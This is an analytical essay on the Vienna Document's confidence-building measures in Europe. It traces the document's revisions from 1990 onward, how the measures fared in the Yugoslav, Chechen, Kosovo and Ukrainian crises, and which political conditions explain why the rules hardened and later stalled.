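The 1992 document also dealt with armies that could grow quickly by calling up reserves. States had to report in advance if they planned to add more than 1,500 troops to an active combat unit, or to call up more than 2,000 in a reserve unit, for more than 21 days. They also exchanged technical data and photographs of their major weapons, which helped visiting officers recognise what they were counting.

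After the Soviet Union broke up, ten of its former republics joined the CSCE on 30 January 1992. The rules had previously stopped at the Urals, but they were now extended to the five new members in Central Asia, including Kazakhstan and Tajikistan. Siberia was still not covered, and Norway proposed including it as far east as the Yenisey River. Russia wanted North American territory covered in return, and the United States refused. Russia agreed instead to provide some data from beyond the Urals voluntarily.

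### Plans, budgets and regions

In the November 1994 version, each state also agreed to explain its defence policy, the planned size and equipment of its forces, and its expected military spending over the next five years. Other states could ask questions about these plans but could not verify them through inspections.

Compliance was poor at first. Lachowski counts 22 states that supplied no defence-planning information in 1994, 16 in 1997 and seven for 2002. Several of these states were new and had little experience of drawing up such plans, so they were not necessarily hiding something.

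A smaller change of wording in 1994 may have mattered as much. Earlier versions allowed a state to request an inspection where another's compliance was "in doubt". The new version dropped that condition, which suited a Europe where inspections had become routine and requesting one was no longer an accusation. But governments still used up most of the available inspections and evaluation visits in the first months of the year, so a country's inspection quota could be exhausted before a crisis began in the autumn.

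The states adopted the next version in Istanbul on 16 November 1999. It mainly added a chapter that encouraged neighbours to agree on extra measures for their own region and listed existing agreements as models. Governments concluded more than 20 regional and bilateral agreements between 1991 and 2004, many of them before the chapter existed. Neighbours could thus accept closer checks than the full OSCE membership would have approved, but the chapter did not require them to.

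Other changes in 1999 were modest, and not all of them favoured openness. Inspection teams could include officers of up to three nationalities, and evaluation teams grew from two members to three. But no state had to accept more than two evaluation visits a month, which spread the visits out and reduced the pressure it could face at once. The host would supply inspection aircraft unless both sides agreed otherwise, which settled the Stockholm dispute in the host's favour.

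France, Germany and Poland wanted to lower the notification threshold to 5,000 troops or 150 tanks, because armies now trained in smaller groups. The other states did not agree, and the 1999 version kept the existing figures.

### Fewer exercises to announce

By then very few exercises were large enough to require notice. Lachowski gives the numbers for each year, grouped here by the rules in force.

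| Rules in force | Notifiable activities in each year | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1987: 48; 1988: 39; 1989: 27; 1990: 10 | 31 |
| Vienna 1990 | 1991: 5; 1992: 6 | 5.5 |
| Vienna 1992 | 1993: 4; 1994: 8 | 6 |
| Vienna 1994 | 1995: 5; 1996: 3; 1997: 4; 1998: 7; 1999: 4 | 4.6 |
| Vienna 1999 | 2000: 7; 2001: 1; 2002: 3; 2003: 1 | 3 |

The number of notices fell most steeply before the states changed the threshold. Lowering the threshold in 1992 may have kept the number from falling further, but it did not restore the earlier flow of information. From 1991 to 1998 no former Warsaw Pact country held a notifiable exercise, so the rule that Western governments had designed mainly to watch the Soviet army produced no notices from the East.

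Some governments filled the gap by voluntarily announcing smaller exercises. Delegates negotiating the 1999 version had considered requiring each state to announce its largest exercise of the year if none reached the threshold. They could not agree, but Turkey began doing this on its own in 2003. States were again relying partly on voluntary notice, as they had after Helsinki, but now alongside binding rules.

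### A timetable for revision

The Vienna Document then went twelve years without a new edition. According to the OSCE's *A new start for the Vienna Document*, foreign ministers meeting in Athens in December 2009 asked delegates to look for ways to strengthen it. The OSCE adopted the new version on 30 November 2011.

The 2011 revision of the Vienna Document incorporated nine decisions, most of them about procedure. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, an article on the revision, lists more precise co-ordinates for military formations, fuller briefings for visiting officers and permission to demonstrate a new weapon before formally deploying it. Under the revision, states should also consider the host's national and religious holidays when planning a visit. The article acknowledges that the thresholds still reflected conditions in 1992 and did not account for how much armies had shrunk.

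The more ambitious change was a binding promise to review the document regularly and reissue it at least every five years. Amendments would normally take effect on the day the states adopted them, without waiting for a new edition. But all fifty-six states still had to agree to any change, and they could keep their promise by reissuing the text without tightening any of its rules.

### Hardening and breadth

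Most of the hardening came in 1990 and 1992. The states made the two-year forecast compulsory for more exercises, lowered the thresholds and limited how often large exercises could take place. The data exchange covered a new subject instead of tightening an existing measure, but evaluation visits gave it better verification than the Helsinki notices had. The unusual-activities procedure required a state to answer within 48 hours, but the state could answer evasively, so the procedure was stricter in form than in effect.

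The extension to Central Asia is harder to classify. It enlarged the area covered, which counts as hardening on the scale used for Helsinki and Stockholm, but it happened mainly because new states joined, and Russia did not have to open Siberia.

The provisions on defence planning, military contacts and regional measures mainly gave governments more to report and discuss. They added few ways to check what was reported or prevent a refusal. The 1994 and 1999 versions did harden some measures, for example by adding thresholds for armoured vehicles and guns and lengthening the interval between the largest exercises, but by then these changes affected few activities.

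The Vienna Documents left some of the most important Stockholm rules unchanged. States still gave 42 days' notice of an ordinary exercise and could still call an alert without advance notice. In 2011 each state had to accept three inspections a year, the same number as in 1986.

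## Why did the tightening stop, and how did the measures fare in crises?

War broke out in Yugoslavia less than six months after the first Vienna Document took effect. That war and the later conflicts in Chechnya, Kosovo and Ukraine tested the rules more severely than the last years of the Cold War had.

### Yugoslavia, 1991–92

Croatia and Slovenia declared independence on 25 June 1991, and the Yugoslav government ordered its army to take control of the two republics' international borders. Two days later Austria, with Italy's support, used the new procedure for unusual military activities to demand an explanation. As Lachowski recounts, Yugoslavia answered within the 48 hours allowed. The answer did not satisfy Austria, which called a meeting of all the CSCE states in Vienna. On 1 July the meeting called for an immediate ceasefire and the return of all troops to barracks.

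Every step of the procedure worked as the drafters had intended, but Yugoslavia did not have to comply, and the fighting spread to Croatia.

Governments used the same set of procedures four more times. In August, Hungarian and Yugoslav delegates met to discuss troop movements along their border and violations of Hungarian airspace. At the end of October, after Yugoslav aircraft bombed the Hungarian town of Barcs, Hungary protested and cited a related procedure for dangerous incidents. In January 1992, Yugoslav fighters shot down a helicopter carrying European Community monitors over Croatia, and Portugal used the same procedure on the Community's behalf. The Yugoslav army apologised but partly blamed the monitors. The Community's members found this inadequate, but the other states did nothing more. In April, Yugoslavia accused Hungary of military activities with Croatian forces, and Hungary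 rejected the charge.

Lachowski concludes that the CSCE was ill-equipped for a civil war and had too few instruments. That is fair, although the European Community and NATO had more instruments and did not stop the war either.

### Chechnya and the argument about internal wars

When Russia sent its army into the breakaway republic of Chechnya in December 1994, it did not give the notice of troop concentrations that the Vienna Document required. Russian delegates said the rules on notice and observation did not apply to a domestic crisis. They argued that Russia was defending its territorial integrity, that no other state was in danger and that press coverage made the operation transparent enough. Soviet delegates had made much the same argument about the Baltic republics in 1991.

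Other delegations rejected all of this, and at the yearly review meeting in March 1995 Russia accepted that the measures were relevant to Chechnya. This settled the principle but produced no information about the troops already there.

The concession made some difference in the second Chechen war. On 8 October 1999 Russia confirmed that its forces in the North Caucasus exceeded some of the thresholds, and in February 2000 it reported about 375 tanks, 2,210 armoured combat vehicles, 740 artillery pieces and 46,000 troops. It also invited German officers to inspect an area next to Chechnya that month. The reported figures apparently left out the internal security forces, and Lachowski puts the probable troop total at 100,000.

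From 19 to 22 June, officers from 22 states visited two Russian divisions, one of them at Khankala, outside the Chechen capital, Grozny. Several governments complained that Russia had restricted the number of visitors and provided out-of-date information. But they valued the visit, because foreign officers had never before entered an active war zone under these arrangements. Russian forces had taken Grozny by then, so Russia had less to hide than it had the previous autumn.

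### NATO restricts inspectors in the Kosovo war

In the spring of 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, Russia sent inspectors to Macedonia and Albania, where NATO had troops. Russia complained that both countries kept its inspectors away from places where NATO or American forces were stationed, and that American commanders would not brief them. Albania also delayed the inspectors' flight, diverted it to another entry point and refused them an aircraft. Russia calculated that NATO had more than 13,000 troops in Macedonia, enough to require an invitation to observers.

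NATO and the two host governments cited the danger of the area and the exception for sensitive points. They said no helicopter met safety standards and that relief flights had forced a change of entry point. According to Lachowski, American commanders feared that Russia would pass what its inspectors saw to Yugoslavia. The German government found this argument unconvincing for a force on a humanitarian mission, and German and British commanders did brief the inspectors. Russian observers finally came in July, after the bombing had ended.

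During the same campaign, NATO let Russia inspect two air bases under the CFE treaty: Taszár in Hungary and Aviano in Italy, the main base for the bombing. NATO may have allowed these inspections because a treaty holds better in wartime than a political promise, or because the two bases lay farther from the front than the troops in Macedonia and Albania. One case is not enough to separate the effect of the law from that of distance.

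The Western record on answering questions was mixed too. In April 1999 Belarus asked seven states to justify the campaign and explain the size of their forces. Italy, Britain and Macedonia missed the 48-hour deadline, and Bosnia and Herzegovina did not reply.

### Refusals in quieter times

Some governments refused inspections when no attack was expected. Armenia refused a Turkish team in September 1993, during its war with Azerbaijan. In March 2000 Uzbekistan told the United States that it could not organise an inspection at such short notice, and in August it refused another, citing money and technical problems. Tajikistan refused a Spanish team that October. Moldova refused a German one that year, claiming circumstances beyond its control.

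Other governments usually tolerated such cases because they attributed them to poverty or inexperience. Routine verification continued, with an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012. But this tolerance meant that a government with something to hide could give the same excuses as one that was merely short of money.

### Why the revisions slowed before they stopped

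Russia's later refusal to revise the Vienna Document explains only part of the stagnation. In 1999, several years before relations broke down, governments could not agree to lower the notification threshold. Western governments gave the document little attention in the 2000s, when they were fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq and saw no army in Europe that might attack them. Only a few exercises a year were large enough to announce, so the rules looked adequate.

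NATO members would not ratify the 1999 adaptation of the CFE treaty while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007. The dispute complicated any work on the Vienna Document, because it covered many of the same forces as the treaty.

The states followed the 2011 edition with four smaller decisions in 2012 and 2013, known as Vienna Document Plus. One provided for notice of major exercises below the thresholds, a measure governments had failed to agree on in 1999. So the states could still agree by consensus on modest tightening two years before the war in Ukraine. In 2011 they had also promised to reissue the document at least every five years, but they missed the 2016 deadline, and fifteen years after the promise the 2011 edition is still the latest.

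### Ukraine in 2014

On 26 February 2014, as Russian soldiers without insignia were taking control of Crimea, President Vladimir Putin ordered a readiness exercise in western Russia. The defence ministry said it involved about 150,000 troops, more than sixteen times the notification threshold. Because the exercise was an alert, it was exempt from advance notice. Western governments had wanted that exemption in 1986 for their own training, and it let Russia move a large army near Ukraine while it was still unclear what was happening in Crimea.

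Ukraine used the Vienna Document to let other governments see the situation for themselves. In March it invited unarmed officers from many of them, but armed men stopped the group from entering Crimea. By October, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits in Ukraine, more visits than the yearly quotas could have required of any state. Eleven states, including Ukraine, took part in five visits to Russia.

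Inspectors could not enter the parts of Ukraine outside the government's control, where inspections were most needed. On 25 April 2014, separatists in the eastern town of Sloviansk seized a German-led team and held it for eight days. The Vienna Document's drafters had assumed that a host government could guarantee access to its own territory, and made no provision for a war in which the attacker denied taking part and armed groups controlled the roads.

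Russia, meanwhile, continued to use its own rights under the document. In April 2015 it sent inspectors to Joint Warrior, a NATO exercise off Scotland.

### Alerts and divided exercises

Russia kept holding large exercises without notice, and by late 2020 Western forces were also holding more of them near borders at short notice. Wolfgang Zellner, a German researcher on European security, wrote then that mutual deterrence had replaced the mixture of co-operation and deterrence that lasted until the early 2000s. A government that relies on deterrence has less reason to reassure its neighbours, because it wants them to worry a little about what its army can do.

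States could also get round the rules by dividing an exercise into parts under separate commands, so that each part stayed below the thresholds. For Zapad-2017, the successor to the Soviet exercises of that name, Russia and Belarus reported about 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers from every state. NATO officials believed the real number was several times larger, counting simultaneous exercises elsewhere in Russia. For Zapad-2021, Belarus reported 12,800 troops on its territory, while the Russian defence ministry gave a figure of 200,000 for the whole exercise.

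The two governments may have complied with the letter of the document. But a neighbour learned very little from a notice of 12,700 troops if it had to estimate for itself how many other troops were exercising at the same time under the same plan.

### The failed modernisation

From 2016, Western governments tried to close these gaps. They and others proposed:

- lower thresholds for notice
- more inspections, or larger and stronger ones
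- a firmer procedure for questioning unusual activities
- independent fact-finding missions
- a central OSCE database of each state's main weapons

Russian negotiators said the states should carry out the 2011 document and the four later decisions as they stood. By late 2020 they were arguing that any update had to wait for a broader agreement on arms control in Europe. That December, 43 of the 57 OSCE states called for an update, but Russia's refusal alone was enough to block it.

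Russia's motives are less certain than its position. Its officials complained that NATO forces were moving closer to its borders, but more detailed rules would not have limited those forces. Russia also relied on alerts more than most NATO members did, so lower thresholds and tighter rules on alerts would have restricted it more. Both considerations gave Russia reason to oppose the changes, and it is hard to see what the West was offering in return. Soviet leaders had given up a large geographical exemption at Madrid in 1983 because they wanted a conference, but by 2016 Russia already had the meetings and wanted something that a revised Vienna Document could not provide.

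In *Reducing Military Risk in Europe*, Anthony (2019) warned that governments were investing in their armed forces faster than they were negotiating restraints. He suggested starting with local discussions on Belarus, Ukraine and Moldova, and adding a separate framework for incidents at sea, where many of the recent close encounters had taken place. Neither idea required reopening the whole Vienna Document, but both still depended on the OSCE states wanting an agreement.

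### The requests before the invasion

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and again from that autumn. Its neighbours used most of the procedures available to them.

| Date | Request or meeting | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 April 2021 | Ukraine asks Russia to explain activity near the border and in Crimea, then calls a meeting | Russia stays away |
| 24–29 January 2022 | Latvia plans to inspect the Bryansk and Smolensk regions of Russia | Russia refuses, citing Covid-19 |
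| 10 February 2022 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ask Belarus for details of Union Resolve, an exercise with Russia | Belarus replies that it is below the reporting threshold |
| 11 February 2022 | Ukraine asks Russia to explain activity near the border and in Crimea | No reply within 48 hours |
| 15 February 2022 | All OSCE states meet at Ukraine's request | Russia stays away |

Latvia had particular reason to doubt the medical excuse, because Russian officers had inspected Latvian forces only weeks before and the pandemic had not stopped Russia from holding exercises. The Latvian defence minister, Artis Pabriks, called the justification "a poor excuse" and said the refusal to allow an inspection in Bryansk, which borders Ukraine, raised suspicions that Russia was hiding the real scale of its troop movements.

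The three Baltic governments had asked Belarus for the numbers of troops, tanks, armoured vehicles and guns, the planned aircraft sorties and the rapid-reaction forces involved. Russia's ambassador in Minsk, Boris Gryzlov, said on television that the forces were below the limit, so there was "nothing to worry about". NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had just estimated that Russia would have 30,000 troops in Belarus, more than three times the threshold for notice. Estonian officials called the reply insufficient, but the document gave them no way to overrule it.

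Belarus was more forthcoming with Ukraine. On 14 February the two defence ministers agreed to visit each other's exercises, and Ukraine's minister, Oleksii Reznikov, called this a positive signal. Ten days later Russian troops invaded Ukraine from several directions, including from Belarus.

### What remained in late 2026

The Vienna Document has no expiry date, and no government has repealed it. But in 2023 Russia stopped sending its yearly data and left the CFE treaty, and it no longer received inspectors. Western and neutral governments went on exchanging data and inspecting one another, so the rules mostly produced information about armies that their neighbours did not fear. Belarus was somewhere between Russia and these governments, and in September 2025 it received foreign observers, including American officers, at the Zapad exercise.

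Russia's position hardened further at the OSCE's annual meeting of foreign ministers, in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026. Yulia Zhdanova, who heads the Russian delegation at the Vienna arms control talks, told the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) that reviving arms control and confidence-building measures was not currently an end in itself for Russia. She said Western governments would first have to give up "bloc thinking" and remove what she called the root causes of the security crisis. She suggested they follow the example of the Soviet Union, which withdrew its forces from Eastern Europe.

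The Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported that Zhdanova also ruled out any independent role for the OSCE in a future system of conventional arms control. She said that, after the experience of its Special Monitoring Mission, verification by the organisation was "absolutely unacceptable". The mission's unarmed civilians had reported on the fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014 until Russia blocked its renewal in March 2022. Under the Vienna Document, however, governments inspect one another and the OSCE does not judge the results. Her objection to OSCE verification therefore leaves some room for inspections between states, although her other conditions make them unlikely soon.

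The ministers' meeting in Lugano closed without a decision on who should chair the organisation from 2027. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway had openly sought the 2027 chair, but none had every state's support, according to Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026). Switzerland, which held the chair in 2026, had proposed choosing the next three chairs together and said in November that a large majority supported this. The American and Russian foreign ministers did not attend the meeting.

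The Swiss state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, warned that if the states did not agree on the OSCE's future chairmanship by 31 December, there would be no permanent council, committee meetings or decisions. Noovo Info's *L'OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026) quotes him asking the delegates whether they really wanted that.

The states could still agree on some matters. On 27 November they had adopted the organisation's 2027 budget (OSCE, 2026). That month, delegates from 17 states in its Forum for Security Co-operation, the body responsible for the Vienna Document, made their first joint visit to Ukraine since the invasion, according to the Ukrainian state agency Ukrinform (2026). They went to see the effects of the war and Ukraine's new weapons. Such a visit, voluntary for both host and visitors, had largely replaced the document's inspections as a source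 of military information about the war.

### How consensus protected the rules and froze them

The measures had no legal force. They drew much of their authority from consensus, since every state had to agree to each rule and none could say that others had imposed it. When Russia denied in 1994 that the rules covered Chechnya, other governments could point to a text that Russia had accepted that same month, and Russia backed down on the principle. The consensus requirement kept the 43 states from strengthening the 2011 document, but it also protected the existing rules by preventing Russia from voting to weaken them.

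In 1991, the consensus rule allowed the Yugoslav government to block CSCE resolutions about its own war. In January 1992 the states agreed that in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" they could take political action without the consent of the state concerned. They used this rule, known as consensus minus one, to suspend Yugoslavia that July.

In March 1993 the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and Ukraine proposed going further by applying consensus minus one to serious breaches of military commitments. That November, the states adopted a list of measures for local crises, including demilitarised zones, extra inspections and limits on heavy weapons. Austria, Hungary and Poland said that consensus minus one should govern the use of these measures in future. But the text committed no state to accept any of them, and Lachowski blames some of its vague wording on Russia's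 wish to remain free to act in the former Soviet republics. Governments hardly ever used the list in the crises that followed.

Ukraine was one of the states that asked for the stronger rule in 1993, and it would have had the most cause to use it in 2014 and 2022. The other states could have voted to condemn Russia or suspend it, as they had suspended Yugoslavia, but inspectors would still have needed Russian permission to cross the border and reach Bryansk. The veto prevented the rules from keeping up with the armies they covered, but removing it would not by itself have brought Russia under stricter ones, because a document adopted without Russia would have bound only the governments that already wanted to comply.

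### Did the measures fail?

The measures did not prevent war in Yugoslavia or Ukraine, but their designers had a narrower aim. Holst, the Norwegian analyst, thought the stricter measures that followed Helsinki were meant to reduce the danger of surprise attack. They can do this if they make preparations visible, but they cannot change the mind of a government that has decided to attack openly. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine was not much of a surprise. The United States had been warning of it for months, though mainly on the strength of its own intelligence, so the Vienna Document deserves little credit for the warning.

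Pabriks's complaint in January 2022 suggests a more favourable view of the measures, in which the refusals were a warning. An honest government has good reason to admit inspectors, so a refusal gives neighbours cause to prepare. Russia would have found it easier to stay silent if it had never promised to answer.

Refusals were a poor guide to what would happen next. Russia stayed away from a meeting about its troops in April 2021 and did not invade that spring, but it stayed away from another in February 2022 and invaded nine days later. Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Moldova turned inspectors away in 2000 but did not attack anyone. A refusal was useful when it confirmed other evidence, such as satellite pictures of field hospitals and tank columns, but a government relying on the refusal alone could not have told the two Russian build-ups apart. Reassurance could also mislead, as Ukraine's agreement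 with Belarus did.

The third view is that such measures suit only calm periods. In her preface to Lachowski's report, Alyson Bailes, then SIPRI's director, wrote that they had proved "most impotent" in actual conflicts. The record mostly supports this view, but the view does not explain why Ukraine accepted 19 visits in the middle of a war, or why Russia took foreign officers to Chechnya in 2000 after refusing to report its troops there in 1994. Both hosts wanted other governments to see what was happening, Ukraine because it wanted witnesses and Russia because it wanted to show that it had control. Russia had no such wish in February 2022, and neither did the American commanders who kept Russian inspectors at a distance in 1999. The state of relations mattered, but the measures depended more directly on whether the government under suspicion would gain from being believed.

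## Which conditions drove the hardening?

The wish to be believed helps explain how states used the rules, but not why they made the rules stricter in 1983 and 1986 after rejecting milder changes in 1978. East–West relations, the Soviet leadership, the record of compliance and the state of other negotiations all changed in those years, and different writers have credited each of these changes with the hardening.

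Those writers claim that a condition was necessary for the rules to harden, or that it was sufficient. A condition is necessary if the rules never hardened without it, and sufficient if they hardened every time it was present. Setting a date for the next meeting might be necessary but not sufficient, because governments can meet without agreeing on anything.

### Eight conditions at seven steps

In the table, "yes" means the condition clearly held while governments worked towards that step, and "partly" means it held weakly or only some of the time. "New leadership" refers to Moscow, except in the 1990 entry, where it refers to the new governments of Eastern Europe. The last column covers states' own means of watching their neighbours, chiefly satellites.

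| Step and result | Détente | Scheduled follow-up | Verification already in place | New leadership | Poor compliance so far | Linkage to other issues | Mediators | Independent means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975: voluntary pledge | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belgrade, 1978: no new rules | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
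| Madrid, 1983: mandate for binding rules | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stockholm, 1986: binding rules with inspections | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Vienna, 1990: data exchange and evaluation visits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Updates to 1999: tighter in 1992, little afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
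| After 2011: small additions until 2013, then none | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. Yuri Andropov succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, ten months before the Madrid mandate, so 1983 counts as a "yes" for new leadership. Vladimir Putin's return to the Russian presidency in 2012 does not count, because he had never really left power while serving as prime minister.

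### Why a new leader was not enough

New leadership matches the results better than any other condition. Moscow or Eastern Europe had recently changed leaders each time the rules hardened, but neither had before the Belgrade meeting or during the stalemate after 2011.

At Madrid, though, the match is largely a coincidence. More than a year before Andropov took over, Brezhnev had offered to extend the zone and delegates had tentatively accepted the other three criteria. Andropov's government mainly had to accept the last compromises on human rights. Chernenko, who followed Andropov in February 1984, did not change the Soviet position on inspections, and his government, Kosaka finds, took a harder attitude towards the West.

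Gorbachev made a large difference because he wanted an agreement and was willing to overrule the General Staff to get one. A change of leader sometimes brings such a person to power, but two of the three Soviet successions between 1982 and 1985 did not.

A government can also change course under the same leader. In *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures (CSBM)*, the German political scientists Rittberger, Efinger and Mendler (1988) try to explain the Stockholm rules and point to a shift in Washington during 1984. The Reagan administration had tied military talks closely to human rights, but it played down the connection and sought at least a modest agreement. It faced an election in which voters worried about the arms race, and it wanted to help the allied governments that had accepted American missiles despite mass protests.

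### Poor relations and broken expectations

Détente explains the first pledge fairly well. *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, Fisher's essay on what other regions might learn from Europe, begins with NATO's Harmel Report of 1967, which treated defence and détente as complementary ways to become more secure. The treaties on Germany's frontiers followed, and governments started to discuss military exercises only after that.

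But the mandate for binding rules came when relations were at a low. In November 1983, two months after the Madrid meeting closed, Geoffrey Howe wrote to Margaret Thatcher that the British public sensed relations were "worse than at any time since the Cuban crisis of 1962". A mandate therefore did not require détente. Détente was also not enough to produce stricter rules, since relations were much better in the 1990s and the rules hardly tightened after 1992. Lachowski and Rotfeld (2002) reported in *Success or Failure* that governments considered more than 100 proposals for new measures between 1997 and 1999, with modest results. They concluded that the process "in its traditional form has largely reached an impasse", long before Russia refused to update the document.

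Good relations may even have reduced the demand for rules, as the West's neglect of the document in the 2000s suggests.

Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, nearly reverses the argument from détente. He presents the stricter measures as partly a reaction to the end of détente, after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and used exercises to intimidate Poland. In good times, he argues, people could worry that notices might create false confidence, but watching a government misuse them was more serious.

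The dates only partly support him. France proposed its conference almost two years before the invasion of Afghanistan, and presented its four criteria before the Soyuz-81 and Zapad exercises. Those exercises cannot have inspired the design, but they may have made Western governments less willing to settle for weaker measures.

More generally, poor compliance is hard to treat as a cause of hardening. It gives the states that suffer from it a motive to seek changes, but under the consensus rule the state with the poor record must also agree to them, and Russia would not agree after 2014.

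### Meetings, mediators and bargains

Every time the rules hardened, governments had already scheduled another meeting. They had also scheduled one at Belgrade and after 2011, when the rules did not harden, so a scheduled meeting was not sufficient. It may have been necessary for the 1983 mandate, since the Madrid meeting might never have opened without a date fixed in advance.

Rittberger and colleagues explain how the meetings could advance confidence-building measures even when the superpowers had little interest in them. Smaller states were more exposed to attack and cared more about foreign military exercises. Since every state had to consent, they could influence what the conference discussed. Either superpower could have wrecked the whole process, but neither wanted the blame. The Vienna meeting, due in November 1986, then put pressure on the negotiators in Stockholm to finish.

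A deadline works this way only if missing it leaves states worse off. If the Stockholm delegates had failed, they would have had no new rules, and governments would have opened the Vienna meeting with a public failure. When the OSCE states missed their 2016 deadline for reissuing the Vienna Document, the old text stayed in force, so any state that preferred the existing rules could let the date pass.

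Mediators have a similar record. The neutral and non-aligned states supplied much of the Madrid text, but they had earlier tried and failed to save the military part of the Belgrade meeting. A good draft helps when both sides want an agreement but cannot find the wording. The neutrals were less useful at Stockholm, partly because they had their own armies to protect. Rittberger and colleagues note that Switzerland in particular was reluctant to accept limits that would affect its militia, and that this weakened the group's bargaining power somewhat. In 1986 diplomats from Britain and West Germany, both NATO members, did much of the work that neutrals had done at Madrid.

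Linking confidence-building measures to other issues helped some negotiations and stalled others. Fisher credits linkage with creating opportunities for trade-offs, as it did at Helsinki and Madrid. At Belgrade, the link with human rights blocked progress on military questions, and Russia later used linkage to put off any update of the Vienna Document. Linkage helps if a government wants something in return and can get it, but otherwise it adds a second dispute.

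### Inspection as a result, then perhaps a cause

Foreign officers had no right to inspect exercises until 1987, so inspections cannot have caused the hardening of 1983 or 1986. Inspections are part of the hardening that needs explaining. Only later negotiators could cite them as proof that strict rules were workable.

After 1987 the causation could run the other way. Soviet officers had warned that inspectors would spy, but then received several teams without disaster. Kosaka argues that Stockholm opened the way for on-site inspection in later agreements, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the CFE treaty, the first treaty on reducing strategic arms (START I) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The evaluation visits of 1990 also look like an extension of the 1986 inspections. By then, however, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and their successors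 wanted openness for reasons of their own, so it is hard to separate the influence of those motives from that of the experience with inspections.

Having verification in place was not enough to keep the rules tightening. In 1988 Rittberger and colleagues suggested that states could raise the yearly inspection quota, since the new missile treaty went much further, but the quota was still three in 2011.

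The superpowers had satellites at all seven steps, so satellites cannot explain the differences between the steps. They could still have been necessary. A government that can spot a hidden division from space takes less risk when it relies on a notice, and it can use what it sees to choose where to send its inspectors. But nobody can test this on the European case, because the same states never bargained without satellites. NATO clearly did not regard satellites as enough, since its proposals at Stockholm in January 1984 listed inspections alongside national monitoring.

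### The talks that produced nothing

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) talks on cutting forces in Central Europe opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973, a few weeks after the CSCE began its detailed work. Lord Glenarthur, a British minister, told Parliament that they ended on 2 February 1989 by mutual agreement and without result, although he thought they had improved each side's understanding of the issues (Hansard, 1989).

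MBFR is a useful comparison because it had so much in common with the CSCE. Both sets of talks began during détente and continued after it collapsed. The same superpowers dominated both, with the same leaders and satellites. None of these can by itself explain why the CSCE produced inspections and MBFR produced nothing. Gorbachev led the Soviet Union for almost the last four years of MBFR, which still ended without an agreement.

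American indifference was common to the MBFR talks and the Stockholm conference, so it does not distinguish them either. Jonathan Dean, a former American negotiator at MBFR, wrote that successive administrations saw the talks as mainly a European concern. The journalist Strobe Talbott reported that the Reagan administration regarded the Stockholm conference as "arms control junk food".

Freedman writes in *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* that the MBFR talks stagnated because governments had started them "for political purposes without a clear basis for agreement". That description fits the Helsinki measures almost as well. Lachowski and Rotfeld say that diplomats first included those measures to justify the word "security" in the conference's name. Political motives may make talks weak at first, but they evidently do not prevent strong rules from following.

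The subject of the talks mattered more. Rittberger and colleagues rank international conflicts by how readily states can manage them with common rules. In their ranking, conflicts over values are the hardest to manage, followed by conflicts over goods that states value relative to what others have, conflicts over the means to a shared end, and conflicts over goods that each state values for their own sake. They class the dispute over confidence-building as one about means, because all the states accepted the aim but disagreed about how to reach it. In their earlier research, conflicts over means had about an even chance of ending in co-operation.

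Troop strength, by contrast, is a relative good, because whether an army of 800,000 is large depends on the army opposite. In a negotiation about cuts, each side can gain by having the other cut more, and each alliance was asking the other to accept a worse position. Dean thought NATO had made "a classic arms control mistake" by trying to solve its military problems through larger reductions on the Eastern side. Christoph Bluth, using archives that became available after the Cold War, finds that Warsaw Pact governments sought to keep their advantages while limiting West German forces.

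Troop reductions were also difficult to negotiate because cutting two armies to an equal size requires knowing how large they are, and the two alliances disputed the figures for years. Freedman thinks this dispute helped persuade NATO to play down reductions altogether. A rule on exercises does not require agreement on the size of each alliance's forces. A state announcing a manoeuvre has to say how many troops will take part, and a neighbour that doubts the number can check that one exercise.

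A change in Soviet policy seems to explain why the CFE talks succeeded after MBFR, which they replaced, had failed. Members of the same two alliances took part in both, without the neutral and non-aligned states, but they began negotiating the CFE treaty in March 1989 and finished in twenty months. In a speech to the United Nations in December 1988, Gorbachev had put conventional arms control high among his priorities, as Darilek notes. Once the Soviet Union was ready to give up its numerical advantage, the alliances did not need a mediator.

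The comparison supports two modest conclusions. First, states could tighten rules on exercises when they could not agree on force cuts, because those rules required less of each army and did not depend on an agreed count of forces. Second, Gorbachev's arrival was not enough to produce every kind of agreement immediately, even though his influence looks overwhelming in the Stockholm case.

### Did the measures change how opponents saw each other?

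Each set of rules might also have contributed to the hardening by making the two sides less suspicious of each other, and so making the next set easier to negotiate. Scholars disagree about whether this happened.

Johan Jørgen Holst and Karen Melander described confidence-building measures as communicating "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". Drawing on their work, Darilek describes a chain of aims: notices make armies more transparent, transparency reduces misunderstanding, and fewer misunderstandings make war less likely. By 1983 Holst also hoped, as Fisher quotes him, that governments could "embody and project notions of shared interest" by co-operating on minor military matters. These accounts explain what the measures were for, but governments may share an aim and still fail to achieve it.

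The Canadian analyst James Macintosh argued that, in favourable conditions, confidence-building can change how opponents see each other, and that negotiating and applying the measures matters as well as their content. He called this the "transformation view" in a 1997 book. In a *Letter dated 4 August 1997*, the Canadian ambassador Moher (1997) asked the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to distribute the book to delegations.

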